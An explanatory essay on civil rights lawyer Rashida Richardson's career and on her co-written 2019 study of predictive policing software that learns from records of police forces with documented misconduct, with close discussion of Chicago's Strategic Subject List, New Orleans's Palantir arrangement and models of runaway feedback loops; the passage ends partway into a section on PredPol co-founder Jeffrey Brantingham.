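# Rashida Richardson on dirty data, predictive policing and accountability for algorithmic harm

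## Richardson's career and the police software she studied

Rashida Richardson, an American civil rights lawyer and scholar, argues that when software forecasts crime from the records of a police force that broke the law, the forecasts perpetuate that misconduct. She wants the public to be able to find out about such software, examine it and refuse it.

Both points appear in *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (2019), a law review article by Richardson, Jason Schultz and Kate Crawford. It examines thirteen American jurisdictions that used or developed forecasting software around the time they were in trouble for police misconduct. All three then worked at the AI Now Institute, a New York University center that studies the social implications of AI. Richardson directed its policy research, Schultz led its work on law and policy, and Crawford had co-founded it. The article predates every government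 post Richardson has held, so it should not be read as the view of any of those offices.

### From civil liberties law to City Hall

Richardson earned her law degree from Northeastern University in Boston in 2011. As a student she researched civil rights cold cases for Professor Margaret Burnham, according to her CV, *Professional Experience*. The CV is also the best source for most of the dates that follow. After graduating she spent three months at Facebook, reviewing government requests for user data. From 2012 to 2014 she was a staff attorney at the Center for HIV Law and Policy, where she co-wrote a manual for advocates on laws that criminalise people with HIV.

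Technology became her main subject at the New York Civil Liberties Union, the state affiliate of the American Civil Liberties Union. As its legislative counsel from January 2015 to April 2018, she drafted bills, lobbied for them and advised officials. According to the Berkman Klein Center's profile, *Rashida Richardson*, she led the organisation's work on privacy, technology, surveillance and education.

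She worked at AI Now from April 2018 to October 2020. Besides the 2019 article, she co-wrote two reports there on lawsuits against governments that use algorithms to make decisions, and produced a critical "shadow report" on a New York City task force that had studied such algorithms. She was a visiting scholar at Rutgers Law School from August 2020 to July 2021, while also holding a fellowship at the German Marshall Fund, a policy institute in Washington.

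Northeastern hired her as an assistant professor of law and political science on July 1, 2021. She went on leave the same month to join the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president, as a senior advisor on data and democracy. She told Northeastern University for *Northeastern law scholar with a focus on data justice appointed to White House post* that she thought she was someone who "traditionally might not have been in this office", pointing to her background in civil rights practice.

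The Center for Critical Race + Digital Studies, in its profile *Rashida Richardson*, lists three of her law review articles under March, May and June 2021, before she entered the White House, although the articles are dated 2022. One of them, on how the law should define an automated decision system, is important to her later case for regulation. She proposed that definition as a scholar, and it is not administration policy.

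She left the White House in February 2022 for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law. She served as attorney advisor to its chair, Lina Khan, as Northeastern Law Magazine reported in *Richardson Moves from White House to FTC*. By her own account, she advised on enforcement and policy, drafted speeches, statements and reports, and worked on the chair's priority projects, including rulemaking. She doesn't name any particular rule, case or speech as hers, which is normal for a staff lawyer, so outsiders can't tell which of the commission's actions in those fourteen months she contributed to.

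The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) is the best-known document from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy around the time Richardson worked there. It sets out five principles for automated systems, including protection from discrimination by algorithms and a right to know when such a system is in use. It lists predictive policing among the technologies to which the principles should apply. The office announced the project in October 2021 and published the document in October 2022. Crediting Richardson with it requires care, because she was there for roughly the first four months of the project and had been gone for about eight months when the document appeared.

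The document records that she gave one of the welcomes at two of the six panel discussions that informed it, one on consumer rights and the other on equal opportunities in employment, education and housing. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a colleague in the office, and Ben Winters of the Electronic Privacy Information Center gave the welcome at the panel on criminal justice, where the speakers discussed predictive policing. Alondra Nelson, Sorelle Friedler and Ami Fields-Meyer (2022) signed the release note, also titled *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. When Justin Hendrix interviewed Venkatasubramanian for *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, he said in his introduction that much of his guest's thinking and work had gone into the text.

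Richardson may still have contributed to early drafts of the Blueprint. Her CV lists legal analysis and policy proposals on artificial intelligence, as well as planning meetings with outside groups, which fits the two panels. But the panels are the documented part of her involvement. The Blueprint would in any case be weak evidence of her influence on policing, since it is not binding and its legal notice disclaims any intention to limit lawful police activity.

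From April 2023 to December 2025 Richardson was senior counsel for artificial intelligence at Mastercard. Her remit also covered privacy and data protection, according to TechCrunch's *Women in AI* (2024). She reviewed the company's AI products for legal risk, negotiated contract terms, helped write its internal rules on AI and led its policy strategy in several regions. She described part of her work as increasing Mastercard's influence among trade associations. Earlier in her career she had criticised organisations that, like Mastercard, deploy automated systems.

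Richardson now works mainly at New York's City Hall. City & State (2026) reported in March that Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration had hired her as senior adviser for technology and innovation, to work under Julia Kerson, the deputy mayor for operations, and liaise with the city's technology office. Richardson's CV gives the same title and month. She has also been a Distinguished Scholar of Technology and Policy at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, in Massachusetts, since January 2025.

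Her rank at Northeastern is less clear. In August 2026, the university's page *Rashida Richardson* had "Part-Time Lecturer" under her name but also listed an assistant professorship in political science and an adjunct post in the law school. At least some of the page was out of date, because it still placed her at Mastercard eight months after she had left. Richardson lists herself as an assistant professor of law and political science, with her leave ending in July 2024, and as a senior AI policy expert at the university's Institute for Experiential AI. These sources confirm that she is affiliated with Northeastern, but not whether her professorship is still full-time.

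### How predictive policing works

Predictive policing software analyses data to forecast where crime may occur or who may be involved in it. It builds on crime analysis, an older practice in which police staff look through past incidents for patterns.

Predictive policing software bases its forecasts mainly on past crime records. A record begins when someone calls the police or an officer on patrol notices something. An officer then decides whether the event is worth investigating, whether it counts as a crime and which crime to record. The record typically includes the type of offence, the time and the location. Depending on the system, police may also add records of arrests and calls for service (requests from the public for help).

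Many crimes never enter police databases. The US Department of Justice has estimated that victims report fewer than half of violent crimes to the police, and an even smaller share of household property crimes. Agencies other than the police handle some offences. Richardson and colleagues cite a satirical map, *White Collar Crime Risk Zones*, whose makers imagined predictive policing with a financial regulator's database instead of the New York police's. The map illustrates that such software can forecast only the kinds of crime already recorded in the database it uses.

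The software then makes its forecast by finding patterns in the old entries, such as burglaries that cluster on certain streets or thefts that rise in certain months, and projecting them onto a coming period. In 2019 it was hard to say much more about a given product, because few vendors fully explained how their systems worked or which data each police department supplied. Sometimes outsiders could only infer who a vendor's customers were. PredPol's website exposed login pages for seventeen American police departments, including Baltimore's, but no evidence of a finished contract with Baltimore had come to light.

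In 2015 the New York Police Department signed a contract with Azavea, a technology company in Philadelphia, for a system to help precincts decide where to send officers. The department described its algorithms as a guide for commanders, based on the time, date, season, location and type of past crimes. The software influenced where officers spent their shifts, and so what they could see, though it did not order patrols or arrest anyone. What officers recorded there could become part of the data for later forecasts, and much of the dispute about predictive policing is about this feedback loop.

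### Places and people

A place-based system forecasts where and when crimes may occur. PredPol, the clearest example, advertised that it used only the type, location, and date and time of past crimes. A record might read "burglary, this address, Tuesday at 11 p.m.", with no information about a suspect or victim. PredPol also left out drug offences and traffic citations because, it said, these depend heavily on an officer's discretion. Azavea's HunchLab combined crime records with other data about times and places, and the company promised not to use data on arrests, social media, gang status or criminal histories.

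A person-based system scores or ranks people as likely offenders or victims. It produces a list of named people, such as the one Chicago's police used, rather than a set of locations. Officers can look a person up, visit them or treat them with more suspicion at a stop.

If a place-based forecast is wrong, everyone who lives in or passes through the area may meet more police than the crime there warrants, but the forecast covers a limited time and names nobody. A wrong score for an individual applies to that person anywhere in the city, and they may never learn of it. HunchLab's makers could promise to leave out data about people because a map of places can be made without it. A system that ranks individuals needs such data, and a police department's readiest source is its own record of whom its officers arrested and for what.

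This makes the place-based design look safer, and its vendors sold it that way. PredPol said that excluding drug and traffic cases removed officer bias. Richardson and colleagues reply that officers use discretion in other cases too, since even an entry listing only type, place and time exists because an officer chose to record an event as a crime. They are right that limiting a record to these three inputs does not make it neutral, but this does not show that every type of record is equally distorted. How much a burglary report differs from a drug arrest in this respect is an empirical question.

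### What a consent decree establishes

Anyone arguing that software has learned from unlawful policing must first show that the policing was unlawful. Police departments rarely document their own misconduct, so the 2019 article relies on government-commissioned investigations, court rulings and settlements.

The process usually starts with allegations that misconduct in a police department is systemic, not limited to one officer or incident. The Civil Rights Division of the US Department of Justice investigates and, if it substantiates the allegations, negotiates reforms with the city. A consent decree is a court-enforced settlement of this kind. It typically prohibits the practices the investigators identified, and a federal judge or an independent monitor checks whether the department complies. Some cities instead sign a memorandum of agreement, which usually works as a contract without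 a court order.

Federal investigators reported in 2016 that Baltimore's police had violated the Constitution and federal law, and the city entered into a consent decree in April 2017. In New York, by contrast, a federal judge heard evidence on the police department's stops of pedestrians and ruled in *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013) that the department had engaged in unconstitutional and racially biased practices for over a decade.

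In New York, a court ruled after hearing both sides. The conclusions in Baltimore came from investigators, and the city agreed to a remedy before they could be tested at trial. A party may settle because it expects to lose, but also to save money, to end a public dispute or because it wants the reforms. A settlement is therefore not a finding of liability, the civil equivalent of guilt.

Richardson and colleagues acknowledge the point but use the settlements anyway, because lawyers and officials generally treat the findings behind them as substantiated. That seems reasonable, since a federal investigation that ends in years of court supervision is strong evidence that something was wrong across a department. It is much weaker evidence about any single entry in the department's database, because investigators look for patterns of conduct and do not identify which individual reports are false.

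The decrees tell a department how to behave from now on. Once it has met their terms, according to the article, there is little or no consideration of what to do with the data it collected before. The old records stay in the system, available to any software the department later buys. Baltimore's police expressed interest in acquiring a predictive policing system in June 2018, fourteen months after the city entered into its decree.

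## What dirty data means and what the study of thirteen jurisdictions found

Whether a police force's old records would spoil a forecast depends on what is wrong with them. Richardson and colleagues call records like Baltimore's "dirty data". The term comes from data mining, the automated search for patterns in large databases. It covers missing values, wrong values and non-standard ways of writing the same fact, such as one street entered under two spellings, regardless of what caused them.

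Richardson and colleagues widen the term "dirty data" to include any police data produced or influenced by corrupt, biased or unlawful practices. Examples are records of arrests in which officers planted drugs, records of stops made because of race, false crime reports, and statistics that commanders altered to look good. The term also covers missing data, since police may ignore whole kinds of crime and people who distrust the police report less of what they see.

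New York had several of these problems. More than a hundred retired captains and higher-ranking officers told two criminologists that pressure for yearly falls in crime had led some commanders to manipulate the figures. Some commanders went to crime scenes to talk victims out of filing complaints. Some officers planted drugs or falsified records to meet quotas for arrests and summonses. The database therefore omitted serious crimes and included invented minor ones, so software trained on it could underestimate serious crime and overestimate minor crime.

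Dirty data in this sense differs from both ordinary error and statistical bias. A clerk who types the wrong house number has done nothing corrupt, and if such slips fall at random, they make a forecast less precise without skewing it in any direction. Statistical bias is a consistent gap between the data and reality, whatever the cause. A crime database is biased if burglary victims seldom call the police, even if every officer behaves perfectly. A record can also have an unlawful origin and still be accurate, as when officers stop a man illegally and correctly record that he had a gun. But many such records together can give a distorted picture if officers search people on some corners and leave others alone. Proof of unlawful policing is therefore a good reason to suspect bias in a dataset, but it doesn't establish how large the bias is.

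From 2005 to 2012, Los Angeles police recorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences, which hid a 7% rise in violent crime. The mistake came to light in 2015, after the department had started working with PredPol, though Richardson and colleagues found no confirmation that PredPol's software used the faulty entries. They call it an error and do not establish a motive, which makes the records hard to classify. They are dirty in the old data-mining sense if officers misunderstood the categories, but manipulated if supervisors wanted better figures. In both cases, software using the records would receive the same entries and be biased by them, because every mistake made a serious assault look minor.

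The definition also covers data "distorted by individual and societal biases", even if no one broke a rule. Hardly any police database would be free of such distortion, so the term risks failing to distinguish a corrupt force from a decent one. For the study, Richardson and her co-authors used a much stricter test.

### How the study worked

To qualify, a jurisdiction needed an official investigation, court order or settlement over police misconduct that overlapped with the use or development of forecasting software. For each of the thirteen, Richardson and her co-authors compared the years of misconduct with public information about the software to see whether records from those years were available to train or run it. They also looked for signs of a direct or indirect link between those records and biased forecasts.

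In nine jurisdictions the tainted data was available to the systems. In the other four the evidence was inconclusive. Their appendix gives the details, condensed here:

| Jurisdiction | Years of misconduct | Forecasting system | Link to tainted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | 2010–2016 | City system in development; county pilots | Unclear |
| Boston | 2007–2010 | Federally funded review (2009); plans for a system (2010) | Police data from 2000–2009 |
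| Chicago | 2011–2016 | RTMDx (2012); Strategic Subject List | Arrest and other police data |
| Ferguson | 2007–2016 | HunchLab in St. Louis County | Unclear |
| Maricopa County | 2007–2011, 2014–2017 | PredPol, HunchLab and pilots in four cities | Unclear |
| Miami | 2008–2011 | IBM (2011); HunchLab (2014–2017) | Historical crime data in IBM's system |
| Milwaukee | Since 2008 | Federal grant to the county | Unclear |
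| New Orleans | 2005–2011 | Palantir (2012–2018) | Police data |
| New York | 2003–2012 | HunchLab pilot (2015) and others | Historical crime data |
| Newark | 2007–2012 | RTMDx pilot (2012); PredPol | Possible in the pilot; crime data in PredPol |
| Philadelphia | 2005–2010, early 2017 | Pilot (2010); HunchLab | Police data in the pilot |
| Seattle | 2009–2011 | PredPol (from 2013) | Crime data back to 2008 |
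| Suffolk County, New York | 2004–2011 | Unknown vendor | Press reports of use since 2012 |

The evidence is stronger for some of the nine jurisdictions than for others. According to Seattle police documents, PredPol's data went back to 2008, so it covered the whole period of misconduct. But the Justice Department's formal findings in Seattle and Miami concerned excessive force, which in Miami meant officers' use of firearms. "Dirty Data, Bad Predictions" does not explain how such force would distort the burglary and robbery records behind a crime map. It is much easier to see how discriminatory stops and arrests, as in Newark or Philadelphia, would enter the data.

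Nine out of thirteen is not an estimate for American policing generally, because the authors picked places that had both misconduct and software. The Next Web (2019) reported that nine of the thirteen were "probably using dirty data", which overstates the finding because the authors counted places where the data was available.

"Dirty Data, Bad Predictions" is also inconsistent about Maricopa County. It introduces the county as one of its nine cases but marks the county's link "unclear" in the appendix, and it never lists the nine. Exactly four of the thirteen entries, including Maricopa's, are marked "unclear", so the nine cases are almost certainly the other nine. If so, the total is still correct, but one of the three cases the paper describes at length is not an example of its main finding.

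### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

Chicago is the strongest case because arrest records went directly into a person-based system. Federal investigators reviewed the police department's records from 2011 to 2016 and reported a pattern of unconstitutional force. They found that unconstitutional conduct disproportionately affected Black and Latino residents. They also found officers' reports that video or other evidence contradicted. These reports are a clear example of dirty data, and some had led to false arrests and convictions.

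During the same years, the department used the Strategic Subject List, a set of scores that the Illinois Institute of Technology calculated for it with federal funding. Each score, from 0 to 500, estimated a person's risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. According to the City of Chicago's *Strategic Subject List*, the public version of the data, the formula had eight inputs: age at latest arrest, times shot, times a victim of aggravated battery or assault, arrests for violence, arrests for drugs, arrests for unlawful use of a weapon, gang affiliation and the trend in recent criminal activity.

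The public version of Chicago's Strategic Subjects List, which the city released in 2017 after a legal fight with the *Chicago Sun-Times*, covers 398,684 people. Richardson and colleagues write that more than a third of them had never been arrested or been a victim of crime, and that almost 70% of this group had high scores. But "more than a third" is the share who had never been arrested, whether or not they had been victims. Posadas (2017) counted 133,474 such people in *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?*, an analysis for the research group Upturn. A smaller group of 126,904 people, or 32%, had neither been arrested nor been a victim, and about 70% of them scored above 250, the level at which police said they paid closer attention.

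Even the corrected figure is doubtful. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), everyone with a score had been arrested at least once in the preceding four years. The formula also needed an age at latest arrest, which a person with no arrests would not have. The Policing in Chicago Research Group's *Chicago Gang Database* (2017) notes that the list includes arrests only for violence, unlawful use of a weapon, drugs and domestic violence. Posadas therefore probably counted people who appeared to have no arrests because they had been arrested only for other crimes, such as shoplifting.

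This correction removes the article's most startling statistic but helps its argument. If being arrested put people on the list, a single unlawful arrest could be enough. A gunshot victim with no arrest got no score. The Chicago Office of Inspector General confirmed that the scores counted arrests as if the person were guilty of the offense, even when prosecutors dropped the charges or a court acquitted them.

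Richardson and colleagues make a smaller error when they write that 56% of Black men under thirty in Chicago had a score. Their source, Chicago magazine, gave that figure for Black men aged 20 to 29. The Policing in Chicago Research Group put the share at 46% for Black men and boys aged 10 to 29. Both shares are very high, and these are the people the police stopped most, lawfully or not.

Tainted arrests could easily have decided who was on Chicago's list while having a more modest effect on who ranked at the top. Reporters for The New York Times worked backward from the published scores in *Inside the Algorithm That Tries to Predict Gun Violence in Chicago* (2017). They found that age mattered most, with the score falling by about 40 points for each decade of life. Having been shot or assaulted counted for much more than an arrest over drugs, weapons or domestic violence. High scores also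 went with real violence, as over a third of the people with a score of 500 were involved in a shooting or murder in 2016.

### What RAND found

Richardson and colleagues also rely on an evaluation by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They write that being on the list had a direct effect only on arrests, and later that increased police contact with listed people had no direct effect on arrests. These statements can both be true because being listed is different from having more contact with police.

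Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, studied the 2013 pilot, when the list held only 426 people. That version used two inputs, the number of homicide victims who had been arrested with the subject and the number who had been arrested with one of the subject's co-arrestees. The department refused to assign people to the list at random, but some people with high scores were not on it, so the researchers could build a comparison group. They weighted 17,754 former arrestees to resemble the listed people in age, arrest history and risk score.

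Over the following year, listed people were no less likely to be shot or killed than the matched group. They were 39% more likely to have a recorded interaction with police, but the difference in overall arrests was not statistically significant. However, they were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. That estimate is based on only nine listed people and five in the matched group, so a few cases could change it substantially.

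The extra contact did not account for those arrests. Police told the researchers that the arrests came from officers looking through the list for suspects after a shooting. Saunders and colleagues thought this might have helped solve more shootings. It might also mean that officers looked harder at people already on the list. The researchers tracked outcomes only as far as arrest, so they could not tell whether officers had caught the right people.

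Richardson and colleagues call this the only known validation study of the list, but Saunders and colleagues state that they evaluated only what happened when police used the model's predictions, not the model's validity. Co-arrest links were later dropped from the formula, and according to the Inspector General, nobody at RAND or the police department evaluated versions two to five. The study is good evidence that the pilot failed to reduce gun violence, but it does not test whether unlawful arrests distorted the scores in that version or any other.

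### New Orleans and Palantir

New Orleans used secret predictive policing software in a police department with a record of extreme misconduct. The Justice Department reported in 2011 that the city's police had used excessive force, made unlawful stops and arrests, and failed to properly investigate violence against women. It considered the racial gap in youth arrests too large to plausibly reflect differences in offending alone.

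Police misconduct can create lasting official records. In one practice, officers improperly targeted transgender residents, sometimes fabricating evidence, and used an archaic law against soliciting "crimes against nature." People convicted under that law had to register as sex offenders. They made up about 40% of the local registry, and 80% of them were Black.

In 2012 New Orleans accepted free data analysis from Palantir, an American data-mining company, without the knowledge of key officials or the public. City presentations show that Palantir's system drew on calls for service, police reports, jail phone data, social media and the cards that officers filled in after stopping people. Analysts used it to map social networks and link gangs to murders and shootings. After his conviction, Kentrell Hickerson sought a new trial, arguing that prosecutors had not disclosed the system's analysis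 of him. The city ended the arrangement in 2018 after a public backlash.

That is solid evidence that police data went into the system, and Richardson and colleagues found no sign that anyone had corrected it first. Their evidence about the system's output is much weaker. City documents described the victims and perpetrators of violent or gang crime as overwhelmingly young, Black and male, the same people whom the police had disproportionately targeted. They take this to suggest that the police data had some influence on the output, but grant that there could be other explanations. One is that the description was broadly accurate. Murders are usually recorded regardless of where officers patrol, so a pattern among victims is poor evidence of biased patrols.

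### Maricopa County and borrowed data

In Maricopa County, Arizona, one agency's misconduct could affect another agency's software. A federal court found in 2013 that the county sheriff's office had unconstitutionally stopped and detained Latino drivers, and in 2016 it held several officers in contempt for defying its order. Reviews by Arizona State University found that disparities continued in the office's data through 2017. The Justice Department had warned that distrust of the sheriff discouraged victims and witnesses from reporting crime, which would leave gaps in the records.

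Richardson and colleagues found no forecasting system at the sheriff's office, so they looked at four cities in the county. Mesa is the most plausible place for the sheriff's data to have entered a forecasting system, since it bought PredPol in 2016 and also used AZ Link, a regional platform that carries that data. Nobody has confirmed that Mesa passed any of it to PredPol. Glendale ran a pilot on its own police records in 2012, four years before it began officially sharing data with the sheriff. Peoria used HunchLab and Tempe ran a pilot, but the data behind both was not public.

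Richardson and her co-authors acknowledge that they have "no current evidence of dirty data in any of these systems". But their worry about data sharing is reasonable, because a city whose own officers behaved lawfully could import records from a force that did not. The Maricopa case shows how this could happen but doesn't establish that any such records were imported.

### From overlap to altered forecasts

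*Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* proves less than its title suggests. It shows that police forces with documented misconduct had forecasting systems, and that in nine jurisdictions records from the years of misconduct were available to those systems. For Chicago and New Orleans, it has good evidence that the systems used the relevant kind of police data. The authors did not inspect any vendor's model or measure whether the suspect records changed a forecast in any of the thirteen jurisdictions. That would have required running the same software with and without those records and comparing the results, which secrecy made impossible.

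Secrecy is a fair excuse for the gap, and Richardson and her co-authors mostly write of "risk". They argue convincingly that a department with this kind of history should have to show that its data is fit for use. None of the settlements they reviewed restricted later use of the old data, so departments had no reason to check it.

### What has happened since

Chicago shut down its scoring program on November 1, 2019, after receiving $3.8 million in federal grants to develop it. The funding had expired a month earlier, and the department had not obtained the model it needed to continue without the institute. The Inspector General found that scores were not updated from August 2016 to January 2019. It also found more mundane faults, such as criminal activity dated after a person's death, though these affected few people. Officers had been citing scores in arrest reports for years by the time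 the Inspector General told the department to delete them from its databases and make sure outside agencies could no longer see them.

The study's method depends on someone investigating the police, and its authors were already worried about that dependence in 2019. In November 2018, Attorney General Jeff Sessions had restricted consent decrees by requiring approval from political appointees, evidence of more than unconstitutional conduct, and limits on scope and duration. Merrick Garland withdrew those restrictions in 2021. In May 2025, the Justice Department announced it was abandoning its proposed decrees with Louisville and Minneapolis. It also closed investigations of six other forces, including those in Phoenix and Memphis, and retracted its findings against them.

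A retraction complicates any attempt to repeat the study, because the method relies on federal findings that a later administration can disown without new evidence about what officers did. Fewer investigations would also mean fewer qualifying jurisdictions, regardless of how the police behaved. States can fill part of the gap. Chicago's consent decree, for example, came from a lawsuit by the Illinois attorney general after Sessions's Justice Department declined to seek one.

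Some federal enforcement continues. In October 2026 the Justice Department announced a settlement with Lexington, Mississippi, a small majority-Black city. It had found in 2024 that the city's police discriminated against Black people, used excessive force and retaliated against critics. Bates (2026) reported in *DOJ reaches settlement with Mississippi police department* that the city court had issued warrants over unpaid fines for more than 650 people, roughly half the population. The settlement bans arrest quotas and requires the city to dismiss unlawful warrants of this kind and seek to expunge the records of unlawful convictions based on fines. Unlike the agreements in the 2019 study, it addresses some of the records that resulted from misconduct, though Bates mentions no limit on using the police department's other arrest data.

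## Whether biased police data can be repaired

Lexington's settlement tries to undo some of the records that unlawful policing left behind. A software company could attempt something similar by deleting every entry that investigators had linked to misconduct. Richardson and colleagues argue that this would not make its forecasts trustworthy. Their argument has four steps:

1. Police records reflect what officers look for and choose to write down, as well as what crimes occur.
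2. Forecasting software learns from those records, so it learns the officers' choices too.
3. Police act on the forecasts, and what they find goes into the records.
4. Deleting the known bad entries does not correct the rest.

Hardly anyone disputes that police records reflect police choices or that predictive software learns from those records. People disagree about how strongly forecasts shape new records and how much of the damage can be repaired.

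### Why deleting bad records is not enough

Police departments have little incentive to look for their own bad data, and almost nothing requires them to. It took an analysis by the *Los Angeles Times* to uncover the 14,000 assaults that the city's police had misrecorded.

Even a police department willing to correct its data would act too late, because no method detects biased or unlawful recording as it happens, and forecasting software may take in new entries every shift. In Baltimore, the misconduct went back six years by the time federal investigators reported it. Any forecasting system running in those years would have used the records long before anyone could flag them.

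Deleting false arrests from the data also doesn't fill in missing records, such as a burglary that an officer talked the victim out of reporting. In 2019, Richardson and colleagues knew of no documented way for a vendor to adjust for unrecorded crimes.

Researchers have since tried to repair biased police data. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) builds under-reporting into a forecasting model. It does not distinguish between crimes that victims don't report and crimes that officers don't record, because police forces almost never supply the data needed to separate them. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) describes a more modest method, which looks for inconsistencies between an area's records and those of similar areas. The paper warns that an inconsistency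 is not an estimate of missing crime. An auditor could use the method to decide which areas to investigate, but it might miss a problem that all the similar areas share.

Richardson and colleagues stress white-collar crime as one of the omissions. They conclude that it is more frequent than violent or property crime, citing estimates that 49% of businesses and 25% of households have been victims of it, against 1.06% for violent crime and 7.37% for property crime. But the measures are not comparable. A business has many employees and transactions, and so many chances to be cheated, while the violent crime figure counts individual people. The figures also come from separate surveys published between 2010 and 2018, and they give the share of people, households or businesses affected, not the number of crimes.

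The household figures for white-collar and property crime are the most comparable, and they suggest that fraud is common. Leaving fraud out of a database does not make a burglary map less accurate, but it means that a city with such a map directs its officers toward burglary and gets no equivalent help with fraud.

### How forecasts shape the records

In a runaway feedback loop, police patrol the area with the highest forecast, and the crimes they record there raise its next forecast, until the forecasts no longer depend on the actual crime rate. Suppose two areas have the same amount of crime, but past policing has left 60 records in area A and 40 in area B. Patrols always go to the area with more records and add 20 a month. After ten months, A has 260 records and B still has 40, so A looks more than six times as dangerous.

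Now suppose investigators prove that 20 of A's original records were false. Deleting them leaves 240 records in A and 40 in B. The 200 newer records describe real crimes, so nobody would have grounds to remove them, but officers weren't in B to find similar crimes.

Reports from residents weaken the loop. If people in each area also report 10 crimes a month, the counts after ten months are 360 and 140, and A's share of the records is 72% instead of 87%.

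The rule for sending out patrols also matters. If the 20 monthly discoveries follow the existing 60/40 split, A gains 12 and B gains 8, so the split persists. The bias doesn't grow, but the police never learn that the areas are alike. Adding residents' reports to this version narrows the split to about 55/45 after ten months, and it continues toward 50/50.

Richardson and colleagues describe a wider confirmation feedback loop that also involves the public and politics. People who keep seeing officers in a neighborhood may decide that it is dangerous and call the police about harmless behavior. The officers who respond choose whether to make an arrest and what to record, and their records can be used in the next forecast. Public policy can also contribute. Some cities, for instance, have nuisance ordinances that penalize people or communities after a certain number of calls to the police,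 and tenants can lose their homes as a result. Richardson and colleagues cite research on several of these steps, but no study that follows a forecast through the whole cycle.

### A correction for the feedback loop

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues modeled the runaway loop mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017). In their model, an urn holds one ball for each past record, red for one area and black for the other. Each day an officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball of the same color.

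When crime is equal in both areas, the long-run share of red balls is a random draw from a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the starting counts. If the urn starts with 60 red balls out of 100, the share will usually settle within about five percentage points of 60%. The crime rate affects how fast the urn fills, but not where the share settles.

If crime rates in two areas differ even slightly, such as the 10% and 11% in Ensign and colleagues' example, the model eventually sends every patrol to the area with more crime. This would take a very long time. If both areas began with 50 records, the one with more crime would account for 90% of all records only after more than a trillion recorded crimes.

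The feedback loop runs much faster if old records drop out, as they do in PredPol's software, which trains on data from a limited period. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, and gave each record a 1% chance of being dropped each day. The busier area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but the simulation ended up sending every patrol there. When residents' reports carried half the weight, the distortion was far smaller. The researchers' formula then gives the busier area about 60% of patrols, provided the reports accurately reflect crime.

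"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" proposes a correction that discards some of the crimes officers discover, including a larger share in areas that police visit more often. If patrols are split 60/40 between areas A and B, which have equal crime, officers might find 12 crimes in A and 8 in B. The software would keep 40% of A's and 60% of B's, or 4.8 from each on average. Reports from residents don't go through this filter, because they don't depend on where the police went. In simulations, the corrected urn model converged on the true crime rates. Forecasts from PredPol's published algorithm also centered on the right values once its inputs were filtered, though they remained noisy.

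This correction fixes the overcount that comes from patrolling one place more often, but not differences in how officers behave once they get there. If they plant drugs in A, or write up conduct there that they would ignore in B, A's total will still be too high. The correction also needs some patrols in every area, because if officers never go to B, there are no discoveries from B to keep.

Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail if reported and discovered crimes do not reflect actual crime. Unlawful policing creates that mismatch, so their method is useful for correcting feedback but not dirty data.

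### Whether victims' reports avoid the problem

The best-known simulation of biased forecasts, Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016), combined a synthetic population of Oakland with a national health survey to estimate where people used drugs. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but police records from 2010 showed about 200 times more drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere.

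They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal in the two groups. In a second simulation, they assumed that police would observe 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. The algorithm then predicted that a growing share of crime would occur in those places.

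Vendors had a good reply, since PredPol excluded drug offenses and said it relied on victims' reports. HunchLab's makers said that for minor disorder they tended to use calls from the public, which they considered free of enforcement bias. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where Lum worked, answered critics in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), arguing that even representative data would become unrepresentative once police used the algorithm. This holds if the data include crimes that officers discover on patrol, but a system that uses only victims' reports would largely avoid this feedback loop.

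It would still be biased, though, because victims report crime more often in some places than in others. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) tested this in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, using a simulation based on Bogotá, Colombia. They drew on a survey of about 10,000 people across 19 urban districts, which recorded how many had been victims of crime and how many of those had told the police. They simulated crimes with a model similar to PredPol's and allowed for the districts' different reporting rates. This design favored the software, because much the same model generated the crimes and made the forecasts.

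The predicted hot spots still moved away from places with high crime and low reporting, toward places where people reported more. If an area has 100 burglaries and victims report 20% of them, police record 20. An area with 60 burglaries and a 50% reporting rate produces 30 records, so it appears to have more burglaries. The software would then send too few officers to the first area and too many to the second.

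In the United States, it is less clear who this harms. Richardson and colleagues suggest that people who distrust the police report less crime. But Akpinar and colleagues cite a study in which assaults with a Black offender and a Black victim were reported most often, at 44%, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial pairings. They also cite earlier research that found no consistent link between a neighborhood's poverty and its reporting rate. Victims' reports can therefore distort a map without directing extra police to Black neighborhoods.

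Calls about noise and disorder are a better example of the bias Richardson has in mind. In *Alarming Bias in Predictive Policing*, she points to complaints to 311, New York's non-emergency line, which rise sharply when many affluent white residents move into a neighborhood. A report she cites found that these complaints were then three times more likely to end in an arrest. She asks whether such a neighborhood has become noisier or its residents' expectations have changed. This pattern is a good reason to distrust HunchLab's claim about calls for minor disorder, but it has little bearing on reports of burglary.

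### Brantingham's case for correcting the data

Jeffrey Brantingham, an anthropologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a co-founder of PredPol, accepts that police data contains bias. He argues in *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2018) that researchers should learn to detect and correct that bias instead of rejecting the data outright.

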